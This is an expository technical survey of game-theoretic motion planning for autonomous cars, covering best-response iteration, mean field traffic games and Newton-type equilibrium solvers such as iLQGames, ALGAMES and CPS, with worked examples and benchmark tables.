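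The order of updating also matters. If three cars share the ten-metre task under the same costs, the equilibrium is 2.5 metres each. When they take turns from zero, they give up 5, 2.5 and 1.25 metres in the first round and 3.13, 2.81 and 2.03 in the second, and they approach 2.5. When they update at the same time, each gives up 5 metres, for a total of 15 when only 10 are needed. All three then return to zero, and the cycle repeats forever.

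Several conditions rule out such cycles. One is that the best replies form a *contraction*, meaning that when the others change their plans, a car's best reply changes by at most a fixed fraction, below 1, of the largest of those changes. The rounds then converge to the only equilibrium from any start, whether the cars take turns or reply in parallel. The two braking cars meet this condition. The three cars just miss it, because each car's reply can change by as much as the other two cars' plans do. Potential games give another guarantee for cars that take turns.

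A merge badly violates the contraction condition, because a slight delay in the main-road car's plan can cause a large change in the ramp car's best reply, from going behind to going ahead.

Convergence is easy when later vehicles never disturb earlier ones. *A Polynomial-time Decentralised Algorithm for Coordinated Management of Multiple Intersections* (2022) proves that if each car takes the earliest slot that respects the hard constraints of the others, the group reaches a Nash equilibrium after at most one update per car. The guarantee fails when the players are intersections rather than cars. An intersection may leave one car without a slot at first and then be unable to add it, because the change would force a reset at the next intersection downstream.

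### Hard constraints and who replies first

If the two braking cars must together give up at least ten metres, and each minimizes only its own braking, the car that replies first gives up all ten and the other gives up nothing. The turns stop after one round, at the most lopsided of the infinitely many generalized Nash equilibria. If the cars reply at the same time, they alternate forever between both giving up ten metres and both giving up nothing.

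In *A decomposition algorithm for Nash equilibria in intersection management* (2021), Britzelmeier and Dreves model connected cars that find their own way through an intersection. They replace the non-convex collision constraints with penalties in the costs. This makes the problem an ordinary Nash game, because each car's set of possible plans no longer depends on the other cars. Their method solves the game one car at a time and uses the penalty terms to select which cars update, so the cars don't need to be ranked beforehand. They proved that the method converges and tested it in numerical studies. *A Piecewise Linearization Algorithm for Solving MINLP in Intersection Management* describes this work as the first on intersection scheduling with a proof of convergence, to its authors' knowledge.

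A heavier penalty leaves a smaller shortfall in the gap, but the turns take longer to settle. In the braking example, if the squared shortfall has weight $w$, each car's best reply is $w/(1+w)$ times the shortfall the other car leaves. With $w=1$ the turns settle quickly, but the gap stays 3.33 metres too short. With $w=99$ the equilibrium is 4.97 metres each, and the gap is only 5 centimetres too short. But car 1's first reply is 9.9 metres, and the cars need about 230 rounds to get within 5 centimetres of the equal split. A planner that stops after a few rounds would leave car 1 with nearly all the braking.

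### Racing against a person

Williams, Goldfain and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology ran best-response planning on real vehicles in *Autonomous Racing with AutoRally Vehicles and Differential Games* (2017). They raced two electric trucks on a dirt track, each one fifth the size of a car and weighing 22 kilograms. A computer drove one truck and a skilled human drove the other. The trucks sent each other their positions by radio ten times a second.

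The computer keeps a plan for its own truck and a plan for the opponent. To improve either plan, it makes random changes, simulates the results, and averages the changes, giving the most weight to those that score best. It scores each run with the other truck's current plan held fixed. A graphics processor can simulate more than 1,000 runs per update and make 40 updates a second. The computer predicts its own truck's motion with a neural network and the opponent's with a formula that takes less computation, since it never has to carry out the opponent's plan.

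The cost function gave 5,000 points for passing the opponent and deducted 5,000 for being passed and 10,000 for a collision while behind. When the team applied the collision penalty in all positions, the truck drove timidly and moved aside for the opponent behind it.

The computer carried more speed into corners and drove more consistently, but the human was faster on the straights. At the highest speeds, neither could pass unless the leader made a mistake. The computer made some good passes and braked in time when the human slid wide and cut back in. But Williams and colleagues write that it didn't often both avoid collisions and beat the human.

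Their method is not guaranteed to converge. They point out that the replies can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, but argue that this may matter little in real-time control because the changing situation may break the cycle. That is plausible on a race track, where indecision can lose a car its position. In a merge, a planner that alternates between going and waiting could confuse the other driver.

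### Connected cars that broadcast their plans

Cars that tell each other their plans don't have to compute each other's replies. Bhattacharyya, Ard and colleagues (2024), in *Energy Efficient Automated Driving as a GNEP*, tested this with four connected cars that had to get around a slow vehicle on a two-lane road. Each car receives the others' planned paths, solves its own mixed-integer problem for lane and acceleration, and broadcasts the result. The planner ran at 10 hertz on a laptop. Each car replies only once per cycle, so the rounds of best response happen while the cars are driving.

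One of the cars was a real Mazda CX-7 on a test track in South Carolina. The other three and the slow vehicle were simulated, and the team coupled the simulator to the Mazda. The comparison planner solved the same kind of problem but forecast the other cars' motion from their current positions and speeds. The table shows how much the Mazda saved by receiving the other cars' plans instead of forecasting their motion.

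| Preferred speeds of the four cars, Mazda first (m/s) | Fuel saved | Travel time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 17, 14, 11, 8 | 26.8% | 4.0% |
| 11, 14, 17, 8 | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| 14, 11, 17, 8 | 26.2% | 8.0% |
| 17, 14, 8, 11 | −12.2% | −3.9% |
| 17, 14, 8, 11, after retuning | 4.7% | −0.4% |

In the fourth case the Mazda's steering controller couldn't follow the planned lane change quickly enough at 15 metres per second, and the car braked to avoid a virtual neighbour. When all four cars were simulated, the group used 4.3 to 12.7 per cent less energy.

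Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute the savings to better forecasts, which let the car brake less. The experiment therefore measures how much shared plans help compared with guesses, but it can't separate this from any benefit of being at an equilibrium. Their theorem states that if each car already knows the others' optimal plans, its best reply gives a generalized Nash equilibrium, but in practice a car receives plans that the others made before they knew its reply. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that the cars may deviate from the plans they share, and therefore can't claim that the driven trajectories converge to an equilibrium.

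### Replies that choose lanes and gaps

A single car's best reply can still be hard to compute, because the car has to choose lanes and gaps as well as accelerations. *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Käfer, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) turns this choice into a shortest-path search. Once the other cars' plans are fixed, each lane has a few safe gaps at each time step. The planner makes each gap a node of a graph, and within a node the car may take any position in the gap and any allowed speed. An edge connects gaps at consecutive time steps, in the same lane or adjacent lanes, if the car can make the move with its available acceleration. Each edge has a penalty for missing the desired speed or lane, for accelerating, and for changing lanes.

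The path through this *graph of convex sets* with the lowest total edge weight is the car's best reply. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so the planner solves an easier convex problem whose solution may use fractions of several edges. If the solution uses only whole edges, it is exactly the best reply. Käfer and colleagues got whole edges in all their simulations but have no proof that this always happens.

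In the main test, two cars merge from a lane that ends into a three-lane highway with four other cars. The plan covers nine seconds of driving, in 30 steps of 0.3 seconds. The cars took turns replanning, and their plans converged in two rounds. This took 297 seconds on a laptop, or about 25 seconds per car per round, which is about 33 times as long as the driving itself. In 100 random situations with four cars, the sum of the costs fell in every round, with most of the fall in the first two. Each car rebuilds its whole graph every time it replans, although the other cars' moves often change only a small part of it, so reusing the graph could save much of the time.

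Each car's cost depends only on its own motion, so a reply that lowers one car's cost lowers the sum of all the cars' costs by the same amount. Käfer and colleagues use this to bound the effect of inexact replies. Suppose every reply has a cost at most $\bar\varepsilon$ above that of the best reply. Then a car that could lower its cost by more than $\bar\varepsilon+\eta$, for some fixed $\eta>0$, lowers the sum by at least $\eta$ on its turn. The sum can't fall below zero, so this can happen only finitely many times, and in the long run no car can lower its cost by more than $\bar\varepsilon$.

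An inexact reply can also be worse than the car's old plan and raise the sum by up to $\bar\varepsilon$, and several such increases could cancel the fall. The proof works if a car keeps its old plan whenever the new one is worse. Käfer and colleagues also note that the bound $\bar\varepsilon$ is generally hard to verify, and that the equilibrium the cars reach can depend on the starting plans and the order of updates.

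### A few corrections per time step

A planner that re-solves the game several times a second can start each time from its previous solution. Suppose the two braking cars have settled at 3.33 metres each when the required gap shrinks from 10 metres to 9, which moves the equilibrium to 3 metres each. If they start from their old plans, one round of replies brings car 2 to 3.08 metres. If they start from zero, one round brings it only to 2.25 metres.

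Liu and Liu (2026), in *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations*, build a planner on this idea. At each time step, it takes the previous plan, drops the part the cars have already driven, and makes a small fixed number of corrections, such as two or three, then moves on even if the plans haven't fully converged. The corrections use *Newton's method*, which approximates the objective function near the current plan by a quadratic and steps to where the quadratic's slope is zero. A variant, the Newton-Kantorovich method, reduces computation by calculating the curvature once per time step, or once per vehicle in each round, and reusing it.

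The test by Liu and Liu has five cars at an intersection, a time step of 0.24 seconds and a horizon of 2.4 seconds. Each car's objective penalizes missing its desired speed and being close to other cars. Liu and Liu applied the corrections either to one joint function for all the cars or to each car's reply in turn. When the cars took turns, they needed about 2.5 rounds per time step on average. Both methods took much less computing time than a general-purpose global search, though that is a weak baseline.

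The plans stayed close to those of the global search while the cars were far apart, before and after the crossing. The errors were largest when the cars met in the middle of the intersection, because the game then changes most from one step to the next. Mistakes are also most dangerous at that point. Using the true curvature at every correction reduced the error, more clearly for the joint function than for the replies in turn. The errors stayed bounded throughout the simulation, but Liu and Liu do not prove that they always will. Their planner also got its first plan from the global search, and a car on the road would need another source.

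When a planner can run only a fixed number of iterations, its performance depends on the solution method. *Fast Newton methods for linear-quadratic dynamic games* (2026) simulates 15 cars at an intersection and limits the solver to ten iterations per time step. A Newton method kept all the cars safe. Under the same limit, one method that uses only first derivatives violated constraints and another led to collisions. The cars cross in order of arrival, so the solver does not have to choose a passing order, and the problem is smoother than a merge in which either car might go first.

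### Dropping players who cannot meet

Taking turns keeps every vehicle in the game, even though a car that has left the intersection no longer affects one about to enter it. Modeling both as players in the same game wastes computation. Jamgochian, Menda and Kochenderfer (2022) make this objection to solvers that put all the vehicles in a scene into one game. Their paper, *Multi-Vehicle Control in Roundabouts using Decentralized Game-Theoretic Planning*, uses decentralized games instead.

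Zanardi, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *Factorization of Dynamic Games over Spatio-Temporal Resources*, split the game only where the split can't change the answer. Their starting point is a game with a finite list of states. Each car follows a fixed lane and accelerates, brakes or keeps its speed at each two-second step. A computer can draw this game as a graph whose nodes are joint states and solve it backwards from the end, but the number of nodes explodes with the number of cars. *Factorization* removes nodes in four steps:

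1. Solve the planning problem of each car as if it were alone.
2. List the *resources* each car could still use from each of its states, meaning stretches of road about 1.5 metres long at particular times.
3. Build the joint graph. At each new joint state, draw a link between any two cars whose lists overlap, and give each linked group of cars its own smaller game.
4. Solve the smaller games backwards from the end.

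Zanardi and colleagues illustrate this with two players who must pass through the same spot. Without factorization, the computer has to solve seven joint states with two players. Factorization leaves only the first decision involving both players, because they can't get in each other's way after one has gone ahead.

The linked groups preserve indirect influence between cars, which the pairwise games of Hang and colleagues lose. If car A could meet car B and car B could meet car C, all three stay in one game even if A and C could never meet.

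A stricter list of resources keeps more cars together than necessary, because a car that could slow down might then meet another car, even if it has no reason to slow down. For a car on its own, the second version of the method therefore counts only the resources in its best solo plan. Zanardi and colleagues tested both versions with two to five cars at a multi-lane intersection.

| Cars | Full game: time, nodes | All reachable resources: time, nodes | Best solo plans: time, nodes |
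|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 s, 729 | 0.85 s, 439 | 0.82 s, 434 |
| 3 | 26.7 s, 18,607 | 11.5 s, 4,386 | 8.83 s, 3,593 |
| 4 | 1,568 s, 465,567 | 63.5 s, 12,474 | 54.2 s, 10,041 |
| 5 | out of memory | 989 s, 68,586 | 591 s, 33,685 |

With four cars, factorization cut the number of nodes by 97 to 98 per cent and the computing time by 96 to 97 per cent, which the paper's abstract rounds up to "close to 99%". With two cars, factorization was slower than solving the full game because the checks took more time than they saved.

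The time grows more slowly, but each additional car still multiplied it by 6 to 11 in the version with solo plans. Zanardi and colleagues wrote their program in Python and expect a faster language to cut the times by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The five-car game would still take between 0.6 and 6 seconds. The two-second steps and three acceleration levels are also coarse for a manoeuvre at close range.

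The smaller games reproduce an equilibrium of the full game if the resources cover every way the cars affect one another. For instance, if a car is penalized for keeping too little distance, its stretch of road has to include that distance. The solo-plan version misses some solutions because it doesn't consider that a car on its own might depart from its best plan.

How much factorization saves also depends on the traffic. Cars that cross an intersection in different directions soon separate. In a dense highway queue, each car can reach the space just behind the next one throughout the horizon, so all the cars would stay in one linked group and the saving would be small.

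### Replacing the cars with a density

In a queue of hundreds of cars, one car has little effect on the rest. *Mean field games* therefore replace the other players with the density of traffic. Each car responds to this density, which results from what all the cars do. Huang and colleagues derive such a game for the speeds of automated cars on a single road. They assume that the cars are indistinguishable and have the same cost function, which depends only on a car's own speed $u$ and the density $\rho$ where it is.

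Two equations describe the game. The first keeps count of the cars:

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}+\frac{\partial(\rho u)}{\partial x}=0,\qquad \rho(x,0)=\rho_0(x).$$

The density at a place rises when more cars drive in than drive out. This equation starts from the present density $\rho_0$ and runs forward in time. The other is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation of a single car,

$$-\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}=\min_{0\le\alpha\le u_{\max}}\Bigl[f(\alpha,\rho)+\alpha\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\Bigr],\qquad V(x,T)=V_T(x),$$

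where $V$ is the car's value function and $f$ the running charge. It runs backward from the end of the horizon, and the speed $\alpha$ that achieves the minimum is the $u(x,t)$ in the equation for the density. At an equilibrium, the density that the cars expect is the density that their speeds produce.

One of Huang and colleagues' cost functions shows how anticipation enters. In units in which the speed limit and the density of a standing jam are both 1, it is $f=\tfrac12u^2-u+u\rho$. The terms stand for kinetic energy, progress, and the danger of driving fast in dense traffic. The best speed, within the limits, is

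$$u=1-\rho-\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}.$$

Without the last term, cars would slow down only in response to the density around them, as in a classical model of human driving. When there is a jam ahead, $V$ rises with $x$ because a car further along is closer to the jam, so cars slow down before they reach it. In a simulation on a ring road that started with a cluster of cars, the classical model produced a shock wave that lasted to the end of the run, while under the mean field game the cluster dissolved into an even flow.

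Each equation depends on the solution of the other. One method is to alternate, computing the density from the speeds and then the speeds from the density. This is iterated best response between one car and the crowd, and it converges only for short horizons. Huang and colleagues instead apply Newton's method to both equations at once, using solutions on coarse grids as starting guesses for finer ones. Their finest grid, with 120 road segments and 480 time steps, has about 173,000 unknowns, whether the road carries 20 cars or 20,000.

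#### Back to a finite number of cars

Real traffic has a finite number of cars, so Huang and colleagues tested how much a single car could gain by deviating from the mean field solution. They let $N$ cars drive at the speeds that the mean field game prescribes for their positions. For each car, they computed the best reply while the others kept to their prescribed speeds, and compared its cost with the cost of following the prescribed speed. The largest cost reduction is the ε for which the prescribed speeds are an ε-Nash equilibrium of the $N$-car game.

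They ran the test with 21, 41, 61, 81 and 101 cars and two cost functions. The possible gain, as a share of the cost, shrank as the number of cars grew. Earlier theory proves that the gain goes to zero in the limit for one of the cost functions. There is no such proof for the function above, so the evidence for it is numerical.

The $N$-car game in this test is close to a mean field game because its cars respond to a smoothed density in a window around them, not to the distance to the car ahead. The window extends 5 per cent of the road's length in each direction, which is about one average car spacing with 21 cars and about five with 101. The test therefore doesn't show that the prescribed speeds would be close to an equilibrium if each car had to keep its distance from one particular neighbour.

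#### Why a merge does not fit

Averaging over many cars removes information needed to model a merge. Two cars on 100 metres of road have the same average density whether the gap between them is 10 metres or 60, but only the 60-metre gap has room for a third car. Since the cars are indistinguishable, the model can't represent one driver who yields and another who doesn't. In the limit of infinitely many cars, one car's move has no effect on the others, so the model can't represent a ramp car that moves forward because it may make the main-road car brake.

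The model of Huang and colleagues also covers only one direction of travel. A car chooses its speed directly, with no limit on acceleration, and that speed depends only on position and time. Two cars at the same place would therefore drive at the same speed from then on, so no car can overtake another.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Driving and Routing Games for Autonomous Vehicles on Networks*, extended the approach to road networks, where each car chooses its speed along a road and its next road at each junction. They tested it on two standard networks, and on one of them the combined choice of speed and route led to lower costs than a conventional model in which density alone sets the speed. Adding a road could still raise the total cost under some conditions, an effect known as the Braess paradox. Where roads meet, cars wait in a queue that takes up no space before they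 choose their next road, so the model represents the contest between a ramp car and a main-road car as a waiting time.

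## Solvers that search for one local equilibrium (2019 to 2026)

A merge depends on the gap between two particular cars, which a traffic density does not represent, so a close-range planner has to model each car individually. It can still finish in a fraction of a second if it works on a single trajectory, leaving most joint states unexplored, and accepts a local equilibrium without comparing all the orders in which the cars could pass. In a local equilibrium, no car gains by changing its own plan slightly.

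The search starts with a guess, such as every car holding its current speed, and corrects the guess until it stops changing. As in the search for a joint optimum, the cars usually keep the passing order of the first guess, even if another order would be better.

### A chain of linear-quadratic games

Linear-quadratic games have exact solutions, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues made them the inner step of *iLQGames* (2019), a solver for games with nonlinear motion and smooth costs. It repeats four steps:

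1. Simulate the current rules from the present joint state, which gives a trajectory $\hat x(t)$ and controls $\hat u_i(t)$.
2. Near that trajectory, replace the motion by a linear approximation and each player's cost by a quadratic one.
3. Solve the resulting linear-quadratic game with the coupled Riccati equations.
4. Move a small part of the way from the old rules to the new ones, and return to step 1 until the trajectory stops changing.

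After step 4, the rule for player $i$ is

$$u_i=\hat u_i-P_i\,(x-\hat x)-\eta\,\alpha_i .$$

The matrix $P_i$ determines how the player reacts when the joint state $x$ departs from the prediction, so the result is a feedback rule. The vector $\alpha_i$ shifts the plan, and the step size $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that shift the player adopts.

With full steps the solver often diverged, because the new trajectory left the region where the approximation holds. Suppose a car's current plan is to drive straight ahead at 10 metres per second, and the new rules turn it by 60 degrees. The linear model still gives it a forward speed of 10 metres per second, while the unicycle equations give 5. A planner for one vehicle can choose the step by checking that its cost falls, but a game has no such test. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that a small fixed step, such as 0.01, usually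 works, but they have no proof that the method converges from an arbitrary start.

In the main example, two cars and a pedestrian cross paths at an intersection. The joint state has 14 variables, and the plan covers five seconds in 50 steps. Each round took less than 8 milliseconds on a 2017 laptop, and solving the whole game took less than 0.25 seconds. With $N$ players and $n$ state variables, each linear-quadratic game takes work of order $N^3n^3$ per time step, so a round would take about half a second with six players and twice as many state variables.

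To test how much the result depends on the starting strategies, they simulated three people swapping places in a narrow hallway from 500 random starts. Nearly all runs ended in one of three patterns, which differ in who makes room for whom. Six starts failed to converge and were replaced. Five others ended in trajectories outside these patterns, in which people came within half a metre of each other, although the costs penalized distances under one metre.

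The solver also ran on a small wheeled robot that crossed a room with two people in it. The robot re-solved the game every quarter of a second, taking less than 50 milliseconds each time, and it changed course when one person turned sharply. A motion capture system supplied everyone's position. The robot assumed that the people wanted to avoid it, so it could plan less cautiously than a robot that expects no help.

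The step size remained a weakness. Fridovich-Keil, Rubies-Royo and Tomlin (2019), in *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics*, removed one cause by changing coordinates. If a unicycle car is controlled by its acceleration along the two axes of the map, instead of its turning rate and forward acceleration, its motion becomes exactly linear, so step 2 no longer introduces an error in the motion. They tried 324 combinations of step settings on each of three traffic scenes, and the new version converged more often in all three. It was faster at an intersection, averaging 0.40 seconds against 0.87, but slower in an overtaking scene, averaging 0.51 against 0.44.

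The conversion back to steering divides by the car's speed, so it fails for a stationary car. The penalty for missing a desired speed also has a kink near standstill. Cars in a merge or a roundabout may have to slow almost to a stop, so for the roundabout the team replaced that penalty with a target point that moves along the lane at the desired speed.

### Why the rules may not form an equilibrium

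When iLQGames stops, its rules are an exact equilibrium of the last linear-quadratic game it solved. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues point out that these rules may not be even a local equilibrium of the original game.

The reason is that the players react to each other. In the approximate game, the main-road car's rule is a straight line, so it brakes by the same extra amount for each metre the ramp car moves forward. In the true game the rule bends, because each metre adds more braking as the ramp car gets closer. With a single vehicle, the solver could ignore such a bend, since a small change in the vehicle's own control has no first-order effect on its cost at the optimum. But a little more braking by the main-road car does lower the ramp car's cost to first order. The bend therefore changes the curvature of the ramp car's remaining cost, which changes the ramp car's best rule and then the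 main-road car's reply, and the approximate game omits this effect.

The distance between the result and a true equilibrium depends on the game, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues do not bound it. They describe the strategies as qualitatively similar to local equilibria, and the trajectories in their examples look plausible.

### All the first-order conditions at once

iLQGames handles collisions with penalties, so the cars may come slightly too close. Le Cleac'h and colleagues wanted firm limits, and their solver ALGAMES drops feedback rules to get them. It looks for open-loop plans by writing down the KKT conditions of every car and solving them as one system. Let $D=0$ stand for the equations of motion and $C\le 0$ for the collision and road limits. Car $i$ has the function

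$$L_i=J_i+\mu_i\cdot D+\lambda\cdot C+\tfrac12\,\rho\,\lVert C\rVert^2 ,$$

in which the last term counts only limits that the plans violate or that already have a price. The multipliers $\mu_i$ belong to one car, but all the cars share the prices $\lambda$ and the penalty weight $\rho$. Newton's method then searches for plans at which the gradient of every $L_i$ is zero and the motion is possible. After each search, the solver raises the price of every limit that the plans still violate, multiplies $\rho$ by ten and starts again from the latest plans.

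The prices let the solver reach the limit without an enormous penalty. When two cars must together give up ten metres, each gives up 2.5 metres with no price and $\rho=1$. The price then rises to 5, and with $\rho=10$ each gives up 4.77 metres. The price then rises to 9.5, and with $\rho=100$ the gap is less than half a centimetre short. With $\rho=100$ and no price, it would be 10 centimetres short.

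Using the same multiplier for every car in each shared constraint also keeps the equations solvable. In the journal version of the paper, Le Cleac'h and colleagues examine a three-car merge with 17 active collision constraints. They show that with separate multipliers for each car, the plans could shift in 17 directions and remain a generalized Nash equilibrium. Equal multipliers remove that freedom and make any solution a normalized equilibrium.

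The comparison of the two solvers used 100 runs for each number of players, the same tolerance for violated limits, and a five-second horizon. The times are averages in milliseconds.

| Players | Merge, ALGAMES | Merge, iLQGames | Intersection, ALGAMES | Intersection, iLQGames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 104 | 50 | 752 |
| 3 | 89 | 197 | 116 | 362 |
| 4 | 860 | 705 | 509 | 1,905 |

Le Cleac'h and colleagues calculate that the work in one Newton step grows with the cube of the number of players, so going from three players to four should multiply the time by 2.4 if the number of steps stays constant. The time actually grew by a factor of 4.4 at the intersection and 9.7 in the merge, where iLQGames was faster. The number of steps stays constant only if the first guess is close to a solution, and a fourth car in a merge probably makes a good first guess harder to find.

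The solve times of iLQGames at the intersection were irregular for another reason. With two and four players, the cars kept their distance only when the penalty was ten times as heavy, and the heavier penalty slowed the solver.

In 1,000 merges of three cars with slightly varied starting positions, speeds and headings, ALGAMES failed to meet its tolerances in five cases and averaged 110 milliseconds, while iLQGames failed in three and averaged 350 milliseconds. The ALGAMES failures typically began with a first guess in which the cars coast without any control. In that guess the car behind drives through the car in front, and the road edges leave no room to separate them.

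In simulations with continuous replanning, ALGAMES updated the plans of three players 69 times a second in the merge and 66 times a second at the intersection. Updates in the merge took 14 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds. Since update times cannot be negative, at least one update must have taken more than a third of a second, in which a car at 30 metres per second covers over 10 metres.

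Replanning also compensated for a wrong estimate. In one simulated crossing, a car's planner overestimated a pedestrian's walking speed and never corrected it. The car still slowed down and moved aside as it approached her, because each new plan started from her actual position.

The journal version adds a test on a crowded highway, where a car on the ramp has to merge into a line of three cars. With a planner that assumes the others will hold their speed, the car found no opening in 85 per cent of 100 simulated runs and waited until all three had passed. With ALGAMES, it merged into the line in 96 per cent. However, the constant-speed forecast is a weak baseline, and the highway cars appear to have driven by the same method as the merging car, so they made room whenever the equilibrium required it.

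In another test, two merging cars each ran their own solver from deliberately different first guesses, so that both might, for example, expect to yield. Most mismatches disappeared soon after the start. This can happen, for instance, when one of the two equilibria would require a car to brake harder than it can or to leave the road. In the remaining cases, each car kept to its own equilibrium. Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest that a car should then estimate which equilibrium the other is following and switch to it.

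### Feedback rules with hard limits

ALGAMES computes open-loop plans with hard limits, and iLQGames computes feedback rules with soft limits. A *feedback generalized Nash equilibrium* combines hard limits with feedback rules. Each car follows a rule that depends on the joint state, and the rules have to respect the limits from every state the cars might reach.

Feedback rules let each car influence the others, and hard limits strengthen that influence. For example, the ramp car can edge forward and force the main-road car to brake to keep the minimum distance.

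Combining feedback rules with hard limits also adds computation. An open-loop plan for three unicycle cars has six numbers per time step, while linear feedback rules for the same cars have 78. The rules also have kinks where a limit begins to bind. While the gap is large, the following car ignores small movements of the car ahead, but once the gap reaches the minimum, it has to match them. To plan the ramp car's actions, the solver must account for how the other car reacts on both sides of that kink at every later time step. Extensions of iLQGames with hard collision limits exist, but Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery*, judge them too slow for real-time control.

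For open-loop games, the KKT conditions form a mixed complementarity problem, which a planner can also solve with general-purpose software. The standard program is PATH, which handles many problems besides driving games but was not designed for real-time use. According to *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025), PATH cannot deliver solutions at a high rate.

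### Points that only look like equilibria

The KKT conditions require that small changes to a car's own trajectory have no first-order effect on its cost, which is true at a local maximum as well as a local minimum.

Suppose a car has to get past a stopped truck, and let $y$ be its sideways distance in metres from the truck's centre line as it passes. Its cost is $y^2$ for swerving plus, while $y^2$ is below 5, $\tfrac12(5-y^2)^2$ for passing too close. In that range, the slope of the total cost is $2y(y^2-4)$, which is zero at $-2$, 0 and 2. The cost of passing two metres to the left or right is 4.5. At $y=0$ the car hits the truck and the cost is 12.5, higher than at any nearby $y$, but the first-order condition is still satisfied.

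Newton's method can head straight for that plan. From $y=0.5$ the slope is $-3.75$ and the curvature is $-6.5$, so the next point is

$$y=0.5-\frac{-3.75}{-6.5}\approx-0.08 .$$

The size of the slope has fallen from 3.75 to 0.61. This counts as a success in solvers that, like ALGAMES, measure progress by how nearly the conditions hold.

Collision limits make such points common because the space outside a circle is not convex. When a minimum distance between two cars is active with multiplier $\sigma$, it subtracts $2\sigma$ from the curvature of each car's own problem. Six cars form 15 pairs, and any of them can have this effect at every time step. A set of plans is a local equilibrium only if each car's plan is a local minimum of its own problem while the others' plans stay fixed, so the set fails if even one car's plan is not.

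### Steering away from false equilibria

In 2025 Zhiyuan Zhang and Panagiotis Tsiotras of the Georgia Institute of Technology published RD3G, a Newton solver that estimates which limits bind and treats those as equations. It replanned 29 times a second for two miniature race cars. Like ALGAMES, it stopped once the first-order conditions held. In September 2026 they presented two solvers that also take the curvature into account.

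*Constrained Potential Surgery* (CPS) uses an interior-point method instead of guessing which limits bind. The solver lets its first plans violate the limits, keeps every Lagrange multiplier positive and gradually reduces the violation of the exact conditions. A step counts as progress if it brings the plans closer to satisfying either the limits or the first-order conditions.

The surgery itself concerns the matrix that Newton's method uses. Each row of this matrix records how one car's first-order condition changes when any car's plan changes. The solver splits the matrix into a symmetric part $S$ and a remainder $A$ that changes sign when transposed. It then factors the symmetric part and makes every negative entry of the diagonal factor positive:

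$$S=LDL^{\top}\quad\longrightarrow\quad S'=L\,|D|\,L^{\top}.$$

Newton's method continues with $S'+A$. In the truck example, which has one variable, this changes the curvature from $-6.5$ to $6.5$. The car then moves from 0.5 to 1.08 metres, away from the truck. The next uncorrected step would be almost 6 metres long, so the solver also has to shorten steps that go too far.

The factorization takes about a thirtieth of the arithmetic needed to find the exact directions of negative curvature. But the correction doesn't always work, because of the part $A$ that it leaves alone. Suppose two racing cars choose sideways positions $x$ and $y$, with the costs

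$$J_1=-\tfrac12x^2+c\,xy,\qquad J_2=-\tfrac12y^2-c\,xy .$$

Both cars would rather leave the centre of the track. Car 1 wants to be on the opposite side from car 2, but car 2 wants to be on the same side as car 1. When both are in the centre, each is at the worst position for its own cost. With small steps, the corrected solver moves away from this point if the conflict $c$ is less than 1 and converges to it if $c$ is greater than 1. Zhang and Tsiotras prove a general condition of this kind and acknowledge that strong rivalry can make a false equilibrium attractive.

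The correction can also drive the solver away from a true equilibrium. Let the costs be $x^2+4xy$ and $y^2+4xy$, where the squared terms penalise distance from the centre and the $4xy$ terms favour being on opposite sides. If one car is in the centre, the other does best to stay there too, so $(0,0)$ is an equilibrium, and it is the only one. But the symmetric part of the matrix has negative curvature in the direction that moves the cars apart. CPS corrects for this curvature by moving away from the equilibrium, although neither car could gain by moving alone.

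Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, test each car separately, which matches the definition of an equilibrium. For car $i$ the solver builds the matrix

$$K_i=\begin{pmatrix}H_i & A_i^{\top}\\ A_i & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

where $H_i$ holds the curvature of the car's own problem and $A_i$ describes its equations of motion and the limits that bind. If these conditions are independent of one another, each of them contributes exactly one negative eigenvalue. The car is at a strict local minimum if the matrix has no other negative eigenvalues and none equal to zero. The solver does not have to compute the eigenvalues, because the signs of the diagonal entries in a factorization give the same count.

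If every car passes the test, the plans form a local equilibrium. If a car fails, its plan may be at a local maximum of its cost, or the cost may be too flat there for the test to decide. The test covers only small changes to a plan, so a plan in which the ramp car waits can pass even if that car would do better by going ahead.

The solver uses the same test during the search to correct its steps. When a car fails the test, the solver adds a constant $\varepsilon$ to that car's curvature and looks for the smallest value that makes the test succeed. A common alternative multiplies $\varepsilon$ by ten until the test succeeds, which can overshoot and shorten the Newton step, slowing the search. Looking for the smallest value generally took fewer rounds in merges with two, three, six and seven cars.

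A shift that is only just large enough can also make the step far too long. In the truck example, any $\varepsilon$ above 6.5 passes. A value of 10 moves the car from 0.5 to 1.57 metres, while 6.6 leaves almost no curvature and moves it 37 metres to the side. The step therefore depends on how precisely the method searches for $\varepsilon$. Zhang and Tsiotras prove that the method repels false equilibria when the cars affect each other weakly, and that it converges quickly once it is close to a true one.

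### What happens as cars are added

The tests ran both solvers on merges with two to eight cars, using 100 random situations for each number of cars and planning over 20 steps. In the inertia-corrected method's setup, going from two cars to eight raises the number of unknowns from 240 to 960 and the number of collision conditions from 80 to 2,240.

CPS ran more than four times as fast as existing solvers such as RD3G. Speed matters less for a planner than two other measures, the convergence rate (the share of situations in which the solver satisfied the KKT conditions) and the share of those solutions in which every car was also at a local minimum. Both fell as the number of cars grew, with and without the surgery. The surgery lowered the convergence rate slightly but raised the share of true equilibria by much more, so it produced more usable plans.

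The inertia-corrected solver showed the same pattern in the merge when it started from a single guess. Zhang and Tsiotras then allowed up to ten random starts and kept the first plan with a certificate, which gave a certified equilibrium in every situation with up to seven cars and in 98 per cent of those with eight. Ten independent starts would succeed 98 per cent of the time even if each succeeded only about a third of the time, so a single start may still fail often. A planner in traffic would have to run the starts in parallel or wait for them.

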